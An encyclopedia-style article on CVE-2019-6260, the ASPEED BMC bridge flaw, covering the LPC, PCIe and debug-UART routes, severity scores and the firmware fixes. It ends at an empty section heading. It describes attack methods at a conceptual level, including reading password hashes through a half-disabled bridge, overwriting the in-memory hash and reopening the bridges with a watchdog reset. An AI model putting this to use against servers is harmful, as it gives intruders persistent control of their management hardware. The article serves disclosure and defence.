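# Hardware flaws in ASPEED BMC chips and the concentration of BMC silicon

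## How a server's management controller is connected to the rest of the machine

A baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small separate computer on a server's main board. Administrators use it to monitor, restart and reinstall the server over a network, even when the server is off. The server's main processors, memory and operating system are together called the host. Most servers have a BMC, and most BMCs are chips from ASPEED Technology, a Taiwanese company. In January 2019, engineers at IBM and elsewhere disclosed that two generations of these chips, the AST2400 and the AST2500, let software on the host read and write the BMC's memory through circuits that ASPEED had built in deliberately. Andrew Jeffery, Benjamin Herrenschmidt, Jeremy Kerr, Russell Currey and Stewart Smith found the flaw, which is nicknamed Pantsdown. Their disclosure is titled *CVE-2019-6260*, after the flaw's number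 in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

A BMC lets an administrator remotely view the server's screen, type on its keyboard, attach a disk image and boot from it, read the temperature sensors, replace the host's start-up firmware and cut the power. ASPEED markets its chips as a way to avoid trips to the server room. These functions must work even when the host has crashed or has no operating system yet, and this requirement shapes most of the design. The BMC has its own processor and memory because it cannot rely on the host's. A separate flash chip stores its firmware (usually a small Linux system), user accounts and settings. An auxiliary power supply runs the BMC whenever the server is plugged in, so, as HD Moore points out in *Lights Out* (2026), it starts before any host software and keeps running after the host shuts down. Board designers either give the BMC its own network port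 or let it share the host's network card over a sideband connection.

Whoever controls the BMC can restart the host, boot it from an image they choose and rewrite the firmware that runs before its operating system. Reinstalling the host's operating system or replacing its disks does not remove an intruder from the BMC, because the BMC's firmware and accounts are stored on a flash chip that neither operation changes.

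### Inside an ASPEED chip

ASPEED's BMCs are systems-on-chip (SoCs), which combine a processor and its surrounding circuits on one piece of silicon. The AST2500 has a single ARM processor running at 800 MHz, slower than a phone's. The chip also contains Ethernet and USB controllers, circuits that measure voltages and drive fans, controllers for the flash chip and memory, and a simple graphics device that serves as the server's video card. The memory and flash are separate parts on the board. The server maker Supermicro pairs the AST2500 with 1 GB of memory on its boards, and one board's *BMC Firmware Function Specification* lists a 32 MB flash chip.

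Buses connect these parts. *Host Console Access using Aspeed BMC SoCs* (Jeffery, 2023) describes two inside the chip. Fast devices such as Ethernet and USB connect to the Advanced High-performance Bus (AHB), and slower ones connect to the Advanced Peripheral Bus. A permanent link joins the two buses, so a read or write from the AHB can reach devices on either one.

Every read or write on the bus carries an address, a number that selects where it goes. Many addresses select bytes of memory. Others select registers, which are small storage cells wired to a circuit. Writing to a register makes the circuit act, for example by changing a clock speed, turning on a serial port or erasing a block of flash. The full range of addresses is the chip's physical address space. On the AST2500, it includes the memory where the BMC's Linux is running, the flash controller, the registers of every device and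 the system control registers, which govern the whole chip.

Access to the bus therefore amounts to control of the chip. According to *CVE-2019-6260*, someone who can read and write arbitrary addresses can copy or replace the BMC's firmware while it runs, read and alter anything in its memory, and stop its processor clock, which disables the BMC until someone cuts the mains power. Passwords don't prevent this, because the BMC's login program only controls access through its software, such as the web page. Reads and writes that arrive directly on the bus bypass the login program, and they can also read or change the program and its password list, which are held in the same memory.

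An AHB bridge is a circuit that passes reads and writes from a connection outside the chip onto this internal bus. The AST2500 has several, and they share their outside connections with functions that servers need every day.

### The links between host and BMC

The slow link is the Low Pin Count bus (LPC), a cut-down form of the ISA bus that carried expansion cards in early personal computers. Many newer boards use a successor, eSPI, in the same position. One of its jobs is to carry messages. The host might ask for a temperature reading, for instance, or tell the BMC to restart. OpenBMC's *Management Component Transport Protocol (MCTP) LPC Transport Binding Specification* describes the usual mechanism, Keyboard-Controller-Style (KCS), which takes its name from the chip that handled the keyboard in old PCs. The host writes one byte into a buffer and the BMC reads it; replies travel through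 a second one-byte buffer in the other direction, with a handshake for every byte. (OpenBMC is an open-source, Linux-based firmware for BMCs.)

This message channel already gives the host a good deal of power. Moore found that OpenBMC treats every command that arrives over KCS as an administrator's, so someone with root (full rights) on the host can add a BMC user or set a BMC password without knowing an existing one. However, a program on the BMC receives each KCS message and can reject it. OpenBMC has an optional filter that accepts only listed commands, and a firmware author can tighten it further. Reads and writes through a bridge reach memory with no program in between, so the firmware can defend against them only by switching the bridge off or narrowing what it reaches.

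LPC also carries Super I/O, a set of legacy functions that PCs once kept on a separate chip and that ASPEED built into the BMC. When a server starts, the host's firmware uses Super I/O to assign addresses to the serial ports and turn them on, and can also use it to set wake-up signals. One of the AHB bridges is a device within Super I/O, so a board maker who removes Super I/O to get rid of the bridge also loses the serial-port settings.

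A third kind of LPC traffic lets the host fetch its start-up firmware. ASPEED's chips can redirect these fetches to any region of the BMC's address space, including its memory. OpenPOWER servers, which use IBM's POWER processors, rely on this redirection so that the BMC can supply the contents of the host's boot flash over LPC.

The fast link is PCIe, the bus that also connects graphics cards and network cards. The host uses the BMC's graphics device over PCIe to draw its screen in a reserved part of BMC memory, 16 MB on Supermicro's boards. The BMC can then send the image to a remote administrator. The same graphics device gives the host access to the BMC's address space through a P2A bridge, an AHB bridge that the host reaches over PCIe.

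ASPEED's chips can also present a second PCIe device, the BMC device, for communication between host software and BMC software. Grégoire Layet's Linux kernel patch series, *Add BMC and host driver for PCIe BMC device* (2026), shows its ordinary uses on the AST2600 and AST2700: shared memory, "doorbell" interrupts that let one side alert the other, and two virtual serial ports. On the AST2500, this device also has a P2A bridge, which is more limited and disabled by default.

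The X-DMA engine copies data between host memory and BMC memory in hardware, so a processor does not have to copy large blocks through a window one word at a time. The risk depends on which part of BMC memory the engine can reach. It exposes the BMC's running system unless it is restricted to the graphics area, where the host gains access to little more than its own display data.

Serial ports are the oldest of the links. Servers still print their start-up messages to one, and administrators read them remotely using Serial over LAN. The AST2500 has four serial ports that either the host or the BMC can drive, one private port that usually serves as the BMC's own console, and one virtual port. Jeffery explains that firmware can carry the host's console by joining two of the four shared ports back to back inside the chip. The host writes to one, and the BMC reads the text from the other and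 forwards it over the network. The virtual port needs neither this pairing nor Super I/O, and he recommends it where needs are simple. Replying to a question from the kernel developer Andrew Lunn (2026), Layet explained that with the AST2600's virtual port, the host and BMC each see the registers of an ordinary serial port, and a 16-byte buffer in the silicon passes characters between them, with no cable or software in the path.

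One physical port, the debug UART (a UART is a serial port circuit), also opens a hardware debug shell after a password is entered. The shell can read and write the BMC's address space. The host cannot reach it, but someone at the connector can. Someone on the network can also reach it if the owner has wired the connector to a device that makes serial ports available remotely, though few owners do this.

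### Three uses for one chip

*CVE-2019-6260* describes the LPC, PCIe and serial bridges as explicit features of ASPEED's designs and cites the passage in the company's AST2500 programming guide that covers them. The bridges correspond to two of the three ways a customer can use the chip.

Engineers developing BMC firmware load experimental versions, some of which fail to start. The BMC then cannot take a new version over the network, because the program that would receive it is not running. With a bridge, an engineer can write a working image to the flash from the host without removing the flash chip from the board.

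A board maker can also install no BMC firmware and use the chip only as an input/output device, for its graphics and serial ports. The host must then set the chip's registers.

Data centre servers usually have a fully managed BMC, with its own firmware, accounts and network connection. The host generally does not need access to the BMC's internals, and the owner may have good reason to block that access. For example, a company that rents out whole physical servers gives each customer full control of the host but keeps control of the BMC.

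ASPEED chose to have several bridges on the AST2400 and AST2500 open when the chip starts. This suits development and use without firmware, but it leaves a managed BMC exposed until its firmware closes the bridges. A managed system may still need one of them, however. In a 2022 discussion of a patch for U-Boot, the boot program that most ASPEED-based BMCs run before Linux, Jeffery mentioned at least one managed system whose host firmware needed the Super I/O bridge to set up its serial ports. Zev Weiss's patch, *Disable backdoor interfaces* (2022), kept an option for such machines and another for the debug UART, which Weiss thought useful enough in development to justify its risk.

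### The chip generations

The cases concern four generations of ASPEED BMCs, starting with the AST2400, which came seven years after the company began making BMCs. The dates below come from ASPEED's list of milestones and, for the AST2700, from a 2024 company press release. The processor information for the three older chips comes from *Aspeed family boards*, part of the documentation for QEMU, a program that imitates such hardware.

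| Chip | Generation | Introduced | Main processor | Supermicro board families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AST2400 | 5th | 2012 | one ARM9 core, 400 MHz | X10 |
| AST2500 | 6th | 2014 (announced) | one ARM11 core, 800 MHz | X11, H11, some H12 |
| AST2600 | 7th | 2019 | two Cortex-A7 cores, 1.2 GHz | X12, X13, some H12, H13 |
| AST2700 | 8th | 2024 (samples; volume production planned for 2025) | four Cortex-A35 cores | – |

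The AST2600 came out in the year of the disclosure. A chip's introduction date is a poor guide to when it left service, because a server can stay in use for many years. Moore notes that affected parts kept shipping for years after January 2019.

### Flaw, default or bug

These chips can have three kinds of fault, which differ in who can repair them. A hardware flaw is a defect in the silicon. Firmware can sometimes work around it, but only a new chip removes it. An unsafe default is a legitimate function that the maker has left switched on even for customers who do not need it. The owner's firmware can switch it off, but must do so again after every cold start because the setting resets when the chip loses power. A firmware bug is a mistake in the software, and an update fixes it for as long as the update stays installed.

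The 2019 disclosure includes an unsafe default, a hardware flaw and something close to a firmware bug. The graphics device's P2A bridge is an unsafe default because it is open when the chip powers up, though firmware can close it. The Super I/O bridge has a disable setting that blocks writes but not reads, which is a hardware flaw in the strict sense. X-DMA on the AST2400 comes closest to a firmware bug, since the U-Boot that ASPEED supplied for that chip let the engine access memory outside the graphics memory, while its U-Boot for the AST2500 did not.

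The US National Vulnerability Database entry, *CVE-2019-6260 Detail*, covers the bridges under one number and accurately attributes them to the chips' "hardware and firmware" together, but server owners can't tell from this description who has to supply the fix. ASPEED could change the default only in chips it had not yet made, so servers already in use needed a fix from whoever wrote the BMC's firmware, and sometimes also from whoever wrote the host's firmware.

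## The bridge flaw in the AST2400 and AST2500 (CVE-2019-6260)

MITRE, which runs the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, reserved a number for the bridge flaw on 14 January 2019 and made the entry public on 22 January, according to the catalogue's record, *CVE-2019-6260*. Stewart Smith, one of the five people who found the flaw, published the details on his blog on 23 January. About a week later, Reynolds (2019), in *Security Advisory CVE 2019-6260*, told the OpenBMC mailing list that the project's security team had issued its own advisory.

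The finders named three families of affected firmware: OpenBMC up to at least version 2.6, AMI's commercial firmware, which many server makers license, and Supermicro's firmware. They had seen the flaw on servers with x86 (Intel and AMD) and IBM POWER processors, and had no reason to expect other processors to differ, since the flaw is in the BMC. NetApp (2019), which used the chips in its storage systems, warned its customers about "ASPEED BMC firmware through 2.6". This seems to be a mistake, because the finders gave 2.6 as an OpenBMC version. Owners of servers with AMI's or Supermicro's firmware can't use that number to check whether they are affected.

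*CVE-2019-6260* lists only the AST2400 and AST2500 as affected, but adds that nobody had investigated other hardware. Part of the design is older than these chips. ASPEED's *AST2050/AST1100 A3 Datasheet* (2010) describes an LPC-to-AHB bridge in two earlier chips that lets the host control the BMC's serial ports as if they were the host's own.

The disclosure lists eight items. Six are separate routes into the BMC, four of which are open when the chip powers up. The other two concern the attempt to close these routes. One is an off switch that only partly works, and the other is a restart setting that undoes the firmware's fixes.

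### The routes over LPC

Those who found the flaw call the Super I/O bridge iLPC2AHB. It is a small device among the Super I/O functions that works a byte at a time. The host sends it an address, then any data to be written there, then a signal to start, and the device performs the read or write on the BMC's internal bus. In a comment in its host firmware for OpenPOWER servers, IBM (2013) calls the procedure "fairly convoluted and slow" but notes that it works whatever the state of the other LPC bridge.

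The bridge is open at power-on and gives read and write access to the BMC's whole address space. The researchers who found the flaw rated the risk as high because people already knew of the bridge and some server designs used it deliberately. BMC firmware is meant to switch the bridge off by setting one bit in the chip's LPC controller, but that bit blocks only writes and leaves reads working. The researchers listed this defect separately and also rated it high.

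Suppose that a server's BMC firmware sets the bit every time it starts. An intruder then gains root on the host and tries to replace the BMC's firmware through the bridge. The writes have no effect, but reads still work, so the intruder can copy the BMC's memory and flash piece by piece, including the stored password hashes (scrambled forms of the passwords that the login program uses to check what a user types). The bus is slow, but the copying doesn't depend on the BMC's software. The intruder can then test password guesses against the hashes on another machine. If a guess matches, they can log in to the BMC as its administrator and install firmware by the normal route, despite the write protection.

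To stop the reads, the firmware has to turn off Super I/O decoding, so that the chip no longer responds at the addresses the host uses to reach Super I/O. A board maker can also fix this setting in hardware with a strap, an electrical level on a pin that the chip samples as it starts. Either way, the host loses the bridge and can no longer set up the shared serial ports, the wake-up signals, some general-purpose pins or the mailbox, a set of shared registers that the host and BMC use to exchange short messages. A board whose host firmware depends on any of these must either give up the function or leave the BMC's memory readable. The finders explained the high rating by these side effects and by how few people they expected to know about the defect or its remedy.

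The half-closed state occurs in practice. In the mailing-list discussion *OpenBMC replacing AMI AST2500 BMC fw on Gigabyte MC12-LE0*, a server owner compared scans of the same board from before and after running the manufacturer's flashing program. The bridge had gone from "permissive" to "restricted". A developer replied that something had set the bit that disables writes.

The other LPC bridge, LPC2AHB, lets a BMC supply the host's start-up firmware. It is off at power-on. Once the BMC's firmware turns it on, it redirects the host's firmware fetches to whatever part of the address space the BMC has chosen, which can include parts the host should not see. The finders rated its severity low because it takes some effort to configure, and advised owners to leave it off unless the server needs it, as OpenPOWER machines do.

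That rating depends on the state of the other bridges. The registers that aim LPC2AHB are in the BMC's address space, so a host that can write through iLPC2AHB can also turn on and aim LPC2AHB. IBM's programmers planned to do this for speed, and their comment describes a future version in which the host would reconfigure LPC2AHB to reach all of the BMC's address space directly. LPC2AHB being disabled at power-on therefore protects a BMC only if its firmware has also closed every route that allows writes.

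### The routes over PCIe

The P2A bridge of the graphics device gives the host a 64 KB window into the BMC's address space. The host can move this window anywhere in that space and read and write through it. The bridge is open at power-on.

Firmware can disable the bridge or filter writes through it. The write filters, which are off by default, divide the address space into a few large regions, such as the BMC's flash, the device registers and the main memory, and firmware can make each region read-only. OpenBMC's *Device tree bindings for Aspeed AST2400/AST2500 PCI-to-AHB Bridge Control Driver* states that the host can read every region while the bridge is on, and that the BMC controls only whether the host can also write. Firmware that has to keep passwords or keys from the host must therefore disable this bridge.

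The people who found the flaw gave the P2A bridge a medium rating, although it opens the same address space as iLPC2AHB and is easier to use. They chose that rating because some server makers knew about the bridge and might already have closed it. The ratings thus reflect how likely a given server is to be exposed more than how much damage an intruder could do, so a medium rating shouldn't reassure the owner of a server with an open P2A bridge.

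OpenBMC has a legitimate use for the bridge. In its firmware update tool, the BMC can set aside a buffer in its memory and tell the host the address. The host moves the window there and copies in the new firmware, which the BMC then verifies. But the write filters are too coarse to confine the host to that buffer. Jeffery later published *culvert* (under his GitHub name, amboar), a program that tests for open routes, and in its sample results a single filter covers all of the BMC's main memory. While the bridge is open for such an update, the host can read everything and write anywhere in that memory.

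X-DMA, the copying engine, connects to the chip's memory bus, so it can address the BMC's main memory but not the flash or the device registers. That is still enough to take over a running BMC, because the operating system and its login program are in main memory. The host can reach the engine through either of the BMC's PCIe devices, and the engine is on at power-on. U-Boot can prevent the takeover by confining the engine's transfers to the graphics memory as the BMC starts. ASPEED's own U-Boot did this on the AST2500 but not on the AST2400, so the finders rated the risk low for the AST2500 and high for the AST2400. A company that replaced ASPEED's U-Boot with its own would need to check that its version kept the restriction.

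The P2A bridge on the second PCIe device, the BMC device, is off at power-on. Its 4 KB windows are fixed in place, so the host cannot move them across the whole address space. The people who found the flaw rated this bridge low-risk and advised leaving it off unless something needs it.

### The debug port and the restart setting

The debug UART, the only route that the host cannot use, is available on one of two serial ports, UART1 or UART5. Its fixed password now offers little protection because culvert can supply it automatically, so the main barrier is reaching the connector. The finders rated the risk low but warned about servers whose BMC console is wired to a serial concentrator, which puts many serial ports on a network. Firmware can disable the debug shell with one bit in the system control registers.

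The last item concerns the watchdog, a timer that restarts the BMC when its software hangs. Firmware also uses it for ordinary restarts and can choose how much of the chip each one resets. The "SOC Reset" mode leaves the bridges as the firmware set them, while "System Reset" returns the chip to its power-on defaults.

A server can still be attacked through the bridges if its BMC firmware closes them all early in start-up but restarts the BMC in System Reset mode. An intruder with root on the host can generally restart the BMC through IPMI, the standard set of management messages between a host and its BMC. The reset reopens iLPC2AHB, the P2A bridge and X-DMA, which stay open until the BMC's firmware has started and reached the instructions that close them. The host keeps running throughout, so a program on it can use the bridges during this gap. The gap may be short, but the intruder decides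 when it begins and can repeat the attempt.

The same gap follows every cold start, when mains power returns to the server. It matters much less then, because the BMC starts first and no software is running on the host yet.

The finders rated this item low because they thought designers were unlikely to choose System Reset mode, given its obvious side effects. A discussion seven months later suggests that even specialists were unsure how the chips behaved. Bao (2019), in *Socflash says the bmc is write protected*, asked why a flashing program no longer worked on a server with OpenBMC. James Mihm answered that the program used the P2A bridge, which OpenBMC now disabled. Neeraj Ladkani, writing from a Microsoft address, asked whether the locks survived a reset of the BMC. Sharad Khetan, at Intel, replied that they survived any reset. After looking further, Ladkani reported that ASPEED's chips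 lose the locks during a system reset and concluded that the existing firmware fix was not viable.

Mihm answered that the best anyone could do on the AST2500 was to close the bridges very early, from a boot program in read-only memory. He added that the AST2600 has an option to disable them permanently. Jeffery pointed out that the time the bridges stay open on the AST2500 could be shortened further, because the chip can load some settings from flash before its processor executes any instructions. But that method can't read a register first and change only the relevant bits. Jeffery considered OpenBMC's approach of closing the bridges early in U-Boot the pragmatic one.

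The table lists all eight items with the finders' ratings.

| Item | Connection | At power-on | What it allows | Risk | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iLPC2AHB, part I | LPC, through Super I/O | Open | Reads and writes, whole address space | High | Set the disable bit, which stops writes only |
| iLPC2AHB, part II | LPC, through Super I/O | Open | Reads, even with the disable bit set | High | Turn off Super I/O decoding; the host loses other functions |
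| P2A bridge, graphics device | PCIe | Open | Reads and writes, whole address space | Medium | Close it; filters can block writes by region |
| X-DMA | PCIe, through either device | Open | Reads and writes, BMC main memory | High on AST2400, low on AST2500 | Confine it to graphics memory |
| Debug UART | Serial connector | Open, behind a password | Reads and writes, whole address space | Low | Switch it off in the system control registers |
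| LPC2AHB | LPC firmware fetches | Closed | Access to the regions the BMC maps | Low | Leave it off unless needed |
| P2A bridge, BMC device | PCIe | Closed | Limited access through fixed windows | Low | Leave it off unless needed |
| Watchdog setting | Restart of the BMC | Always available | Reopens the routes that are open at power-on | Low | Restart in SOC Reset mode |

### What an intruder can do

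According to the people who found the flaw, an intruder can use an open route to start a console on the BMC from the host, as well as to copy or replace firmware, change memory and stop the processor clock.

Replacing the firmware has the longest-lasting effect. An intruder can copy the official image, make a small malicious change, repackage it and write it back, which leaves the BMC unavailable for some minutes. The people who found the flaw thought such a change would be hard to detect, because these BMCs may lack secure boot, in which each start-up stage checks the next stage's signature before running it. Apart from the malicious change, the altered firmware would behave normally and report the expected version number. An administrator who used the BMC to check its own condition would be relying on the intruder's software.

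Changing the memory is harder to notice because the BMC keeps running. The flaw's discoverers describe using this method to get past the console's login prompt. The BMC holds a copy of the administrator's password hash in memory, and an intruder can overwrite it with the hash of a password they chose. The login program then accepts the new password. With at least one firmware family, this was unnecessary because the console gave a session to anyone who pressed the enter key.

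Stopping the BMC's clock destroys no data, but the owner loses remote control of the server and the usual means of recovering it. Switching the host off and on does not help, because the BMC runs on auxiliary power. Someone has to disconnect the machine from the mains, either by hand or with equipment in the rack.

The damage can also extend beyond the BMC. Some boards connect the BMC to the JTAG ports of other chips, which are test connections that engineers use to halt a processor and inspect it. Culvert can drive these ports through the BMC, including those of the host's processors if the board has the wiring. *PT-2019-1339* (2019), from the security company Positive Technologies, warns that an intruder could move from a host to its BMC, then to the management network, and then to other BMCs and their servers. Owners usually keep that network separate from ordinary traffic, but a compromised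 BMC is already connected to it.

Before the disclosure, IBM wrote a demonstration program and planned to release it so that server makers could add it to their test suites. Culvert serves that purpose. A maker can set it to report a failure if the host can alter anything (a risk to the BMC's integrity) or if the host can read anything (a risk to its confidentiality). If an AST2500's firmware has closed every other route but has only set the disable bit on iLPC2AHB, the chip should pass the integrity test but fail the confidentiality test.

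### A severity of 9.8 or 6.7

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw from 0 to 10 using a fixed set of criteria, including the attack vector (where the attacker has to be) and the privileges they need beforehand. The scorers of this flaw agreed that a successful attack does great damage, but disagreed on the attack vector and the privileges required.

The US National Vulnerability Database scored the flaw 9.8, which counts as critical. A copy of the entry, also titled *CVE-2019-6260*, shows that the score is based on an attack that works over a network, has low complexity and requires no privileges. NetApp's advisory gives the same score on the same basis.

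IBM's bulletin for its POWER servers, by Harish, *This Power System update is being released to address CVE 2019-6260*, gives a base score of 6.7 for a local attack by someone who already has high privileges. The bulletin lists the attack complexity as high, which would give 6.4; a score of 6.7 fits low complexity. The finders' score falls in between, at 8.8, for an attack from an adjacent network that requires no privileges. They reported some debate over whether the flaw was local or remote, and thought the answer depended on whether the connection between host and BMC counts as a network.

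IBM's choice of vector fits the CVSS definitions better for most of the routes. CERT/CC's *Attack Vector* describes how the wording has changed between CVSS versions. Under the version 3.0 wording, a network or adjacent attack requires the vulnerable component to be "bound to the network stack". LPC and PCIe are buses on a circuit board, so they don't fit that description. "Local" covers an attacker who relies on being able to read, write or run things on the machine, as a program running as root on the host can. A later wording of "adjacent" refers to a protocol stack and a "limited administrative domain", which fits the finders' view somewhat better.

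Only the debug UART justifies scoring the flaw as a network attack, and only where an owner has connected the BMC's console to a serial concentrator. The researchers who found the flaw called that arrangement atypical, and the National Vulnerability Database entry that gives the score also describes it as unusual. The 9.8 score is therefore fair for a rare configuration but misleading for an ordinary server, because a stranger on the internet cannot reach the LPC or PCIe bridges without first taking control of the host.

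It is harder to judge what privileges the attack requires, because an attacker needs root on the host to use those bridges but needs no account on the BMC. Root on the host is nearly full control if the server is regarded as one machine, but it carries no rights on the BMC if the BMC is regarded as a separate computer with its own administrators. The finders took the second view and pointed to bare-metal hosting, in which a company rents out a whole physical server and gives the customer root on the host. Anybody can therefore rent the privilege that IBM counted as an obstacle in its score.

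CVSS can mark an attack like this, which starts in one security domain and does its harm in another, as having a changed scope. None of the CVSS version 3 scores above does so. A changed scope would raise IBM's score from 6.7 to 8.2. The higher score seems most suitable for a company that rents out servers, while 6.7 suits an owner whose own staff are the only people with root. Positive Technologies used the older CVSS version 2 and arrived at 7.7 for an attacker on an adjacent network who has logged in once.

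Companies have not always acted in line with the published severity score. Broadcom's *BSA-2019-785* (2019) lists the score of 9.8 but gives an overall rating of "Low", because the company's Brocade storage-network hardware does not contain the affected parts. NetApp accepted 9.8 for its own products and added fixes to its advisory between November 2019 and October 2020. In November 2021 it announced that it would not fix the BMC in its SolidFire storage systems, which were being withdrawn from sale.

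There is little sign that attackers have used the flaw. In August 2026, the vulnerability tracker OpenCVE listed *CVE-2019-6260* as absent from the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. It also gave an estimated 4.2 percent probability of exploitation in the near term. This is less reassuring than it would be for a flaw in, say, a web server, because an attack through a bridge involves no login program that could record it, and few owners inspect the contents of a BMC's flash.

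### A documented feature or a hardware flaw

ASPEED had described the bridges in its AST2500 programming guide, so it could reasonably object to the word "flaw". Culvert's documentation partly supports that position, because it makes whoever writes the BMC's firmware responsible for securing the bridges. The 2010 datasheet shows that ASPEED deliberately catered for customers who install no such firmware. One of the improvements it lists allows the host's processor to use the BMC's modules while the BMC's own processor is disabled.

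Customers also relied on the bridges. The board maker ASRock Rack instructs owners to install new BMC firmware from the host with socflash, the ASPEED flashing program that failed for Bao. The program's notes list support for chips from the AST1000 and AST2000 to the AST2600. IBM's OpenPOWER firmware used iLPC2AHB for everything except access to the boot flash, five years before IBM engineers helped to disclose the bridge as a vulnerability. The repair on those servers involved the host's firmware as well as the BMC's because closing the bridge would otherwise have broken the code that depended on it.

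A documented feature can still be unsafe. Every page of the 2010 datasheet is marked "ASPEED Confidential", so a server's owner, who bears the risk, would not normally see it and would have had no reason to suspect that root on the host included control of the BMC. The firmware writers did have access to ASPEED's documents, but several of them still left the bridges open. Three separate families of firmware share this omission, so the default probably contributed to it.

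The official descriptions differ on where the fault lies. Supermicro's *Baseboard Management Controller (BMC) Security Vulnerabilities* places it in the "firmware stack", but also says the company was working with ASPEED on fixes. The National Vulnerability Database did not assign a weakness type because it lacked information. MITRE treats the flaw as a fault in hardware design. Its *Improper Access Control in Fabric Bridge*, part of a public list of common weaknesses, uses the flaw as its worked example of a bridge that passes on reads and writes without checking who sent them.

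The example gets the direction of access wrong. It describes a processor on the AHB side reaching peripherals on the LPC bus, whereas the people who found the flaw describe a host on the LPC side reaching into the AHB. MITRE's general test is still useful because it depends on what the circuit checks, not on what the maker intended. As a remedy, MITRE accepts either checks built into the hardware or firmware that configures the bridge to refuse untrusted senders.

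By that test, the only fault in the graphics device's P2A bridge is that it is enabled by default, since firmware can disable it. iLPC2AHB does worse, because the only complete remedy also removes unrelated functions. Its off switch blocks writes but not reads, which no documented purpose requires, so that part of CVE-2019-6260 is a hardware flaw even if one accepts everything else as a feature.

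## How open-source firmware closed the bridges, 2017 to 2022

Developers began the repair in 2017, two years before the disclosure, by changing the host's Linux display driver. BMC firmware could already close the P2A bridge, but a Linux server could then hang because the driver relied on the bridge. The remaining changes were in U-Boot, which added an option to close the routes in 2018. A newer branch made this the default in 2022.

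### The display driver that needed the bridge

The Linux kernel's driver for ASPEED graphics, ast, used the P2A bridge when starting the display on ordinary servers. It read the BMC's settings through the bridge, such as the type, width and speed of its memory. On some chips it also read the silicon revision to decide whether to offer wide-screen modes. The driver could also set up the BMC's memory from the host, which is useful on boards without BMC firmware.

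*Fixed system hanged if disable P2A*, a patch by the ASPEED engineer Y.C. Chen dated 26 January 2017, changed the driver to handle a closed bridge. Chen explained that firmware could disable the bridge on the AST2300 (the generation before the AST2400) and later chips, but that doing so hung the system. The hang probably came from code that Chen removed, which tried to unlock the BMC's memory controller through the bridge and then read the controller repeatedly until it reported success, which never happened if the bridge was closed. Chen's version first reads one location through the bridge. If the result is all ones, which on PCIe usually means that nothing has answered, the driver assumes that the bridge is closed and uses fixed values for the memory.

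This test caused trouble on POWER servers. A patch by Russell Currey and Benjamin Herrenschmidt, *Handle configuration without P2A bridge*, followed on 17 February 2017. The two, who later disclosed the flaw with three others, pointed out that a read through a closed bridge causes a PCIe error. On POWER, the error handling then takes the graphics device out of service.

Currey and Herrenschmidt's version of the driver checks whether the bridge is closed before trying to use it. The host's firmware can supply the settings in the device tree, a description of the hardware that it passes to the kernel. If the device tree has no settings, the driver checks a flag that the BMC sets when it closes the bridge and that the host can read through the graphics device's ordinary registers. If the bridge is closed, the driver uses default values, which they hoped would be enough for a server's standard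 video modes.

They also called closing the bridge "a necessity for security" where different parties control the host and the BMC, and gave bare-metal cloud hosting as the example. The message appeared on a public mailing list 23 months before the CVE. It described no attack and did not mention the LPC routes, but any reader could learn from it that the host had access to the BMC's memory and that some owners needed that access closed. ASPEED knew too. Y.C. Chen had defined the flag, and Herrenschmidt reported later the same day that the company had suggested refinements for some chips. Ignorance of the problem therefore explains little of the delay that followed.

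Only the BMC can close a bridge, so neither patch did. An intruder with root on the host can use an open bridge whichever display driver is installed. The patches made it safe for BMC firmware to close the bridge, but only on hosts with a recent enough kernel. Jeffery, in *MCTP over PCI on AST2500* (2020), recalled that the driver failed to start on kernels before version 4.12 if the bridge was closed. BMC firmware developers don't choose the host's kernel, so they could not rule out that failure.

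### An option from 2018

In July 2018, Andrew Jeffery at IBM wrote *Disable unnecessary features*, the U-Boot patch that closed the routes. According to OpenBMC's change history, the project adopted it on 25 July, six months before the CVE. Jeffery did not mention a vulnerability in his description of the patch. The patch covered both chips. It closed both P2A bridges and LPC2AHB, confined X-DMA to the graphics memory, and switched off the AST2500's debug UART. For iLPC2AHB, it set the disable bit and turned off Super I/O decoding, so it stopped reads as well as writes.

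The patch took effect only on server models whose maintainers switched it on. Enabling it on every model would have left some servers unable to start. OpenPOWER hosts used iLPC2AHB, and Jeffery warned that the patch prevented them from powering on unless the host firmware changed too.

In a January 2019 advisory quoted by the blog Firmware Security (2019), OpenBMC's security team wrote that release 2.6 contained the mitigations for all supported ASPEED platforms. The people who found the flaws, however, listed OpenBMC as affected up to at least version 2.6. Both statements can be true, because the release contained the fix but left it off by default. An owner couldn't tell from the version number whether a server was safe. The team called disabling iLPC2AHB "a bit of a finicky process" and added that a complete repair depended on the platform and might need new host firmware and a newer display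 driver.

Owners needed a way to check the bridges themselves. In February 2019, Jeffery asked OpenBMC for a place to publish a test tool (*Repository for CVE-2019-6260 test tool*, 2019). The first release would run only on the BMC and require a root login, so it could report which bridges were open without showing anyone how to use them from the host. In September 2020, Jeffery told the OpenBMC mailing list that a small test utility was available (*OpenBMC Security Advisory*, 2020).

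### What stopped working

In *phosphor-isolation* (September 2019), James Feist reported that switching on OpenBMC's option disabled KCS, the channel that carries ordinary messages between host and BMC. Removing the step that turned off Super I/O decoding restored KCS. Feist asked whether OpenBMC should offer separate versions of the option for KCS and for BT, another message channel.

Super I/O was the hardest part of the repair. In January 2020, Jeffery thought that POWER-based servers could do without Super I/O but that others might need some of it. He said OpenBMC's mitigation was still optional because of such side effects.

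Closing the P2A bridge also affected the host's start-up firmware. Coreboot, an open-source replacement for a computer's BIOS, had its own ASPEED display code, which depended on the bridge just as the old Linux driver had. In September 2020, Patrick Rudolph's *Support disabled P2A bridge* brought Currey and Herrenschmidt's change into coreboot. Rudolph tested it on a Prodrive Hermes, a board with an AST2500. The high-resolution display worked and the machine started 2.5 seconds faster.

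The time saved came from removing a wait. The bridge on the test board was already closed, but the old display code kept trying to use it until a time limit expired. Rudolph's figure, which comes from a single board, therefore measures the delay caused by running the old code with a closed bridge. It doesn't mean that closing the bridge speeds up a server.

On boards with the DP501, a display chip made by Parade, the Linux driver could no longer read a monitor's EDID after the BMC closed the P2A bridge. EDID is a block of data that describes the monitor, including the resolutions it supports. The driver had used the bridge to read this block from the DP501's firmware, which was in the BMC's address space.

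On 27 December 2020, ASPEED's KuoHsiang Chou proposed a repair in *Fixed CVE for DP501*. It reserves the last 2 MB of the graphics memory, which the host can read without the bridge, for the DP501's firmware and data. If the reserved area is missing, the driver assumes a resolution of 1024 by 768. When the bridge is closed, the driver also skips copying and starting the DP501's firmware, because both steps need the bridge. Chou posted this version 23 months after the CVE became public, so some owners who closed the bridge promptly may have had display problems for that long.

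### The branch that lacked the option

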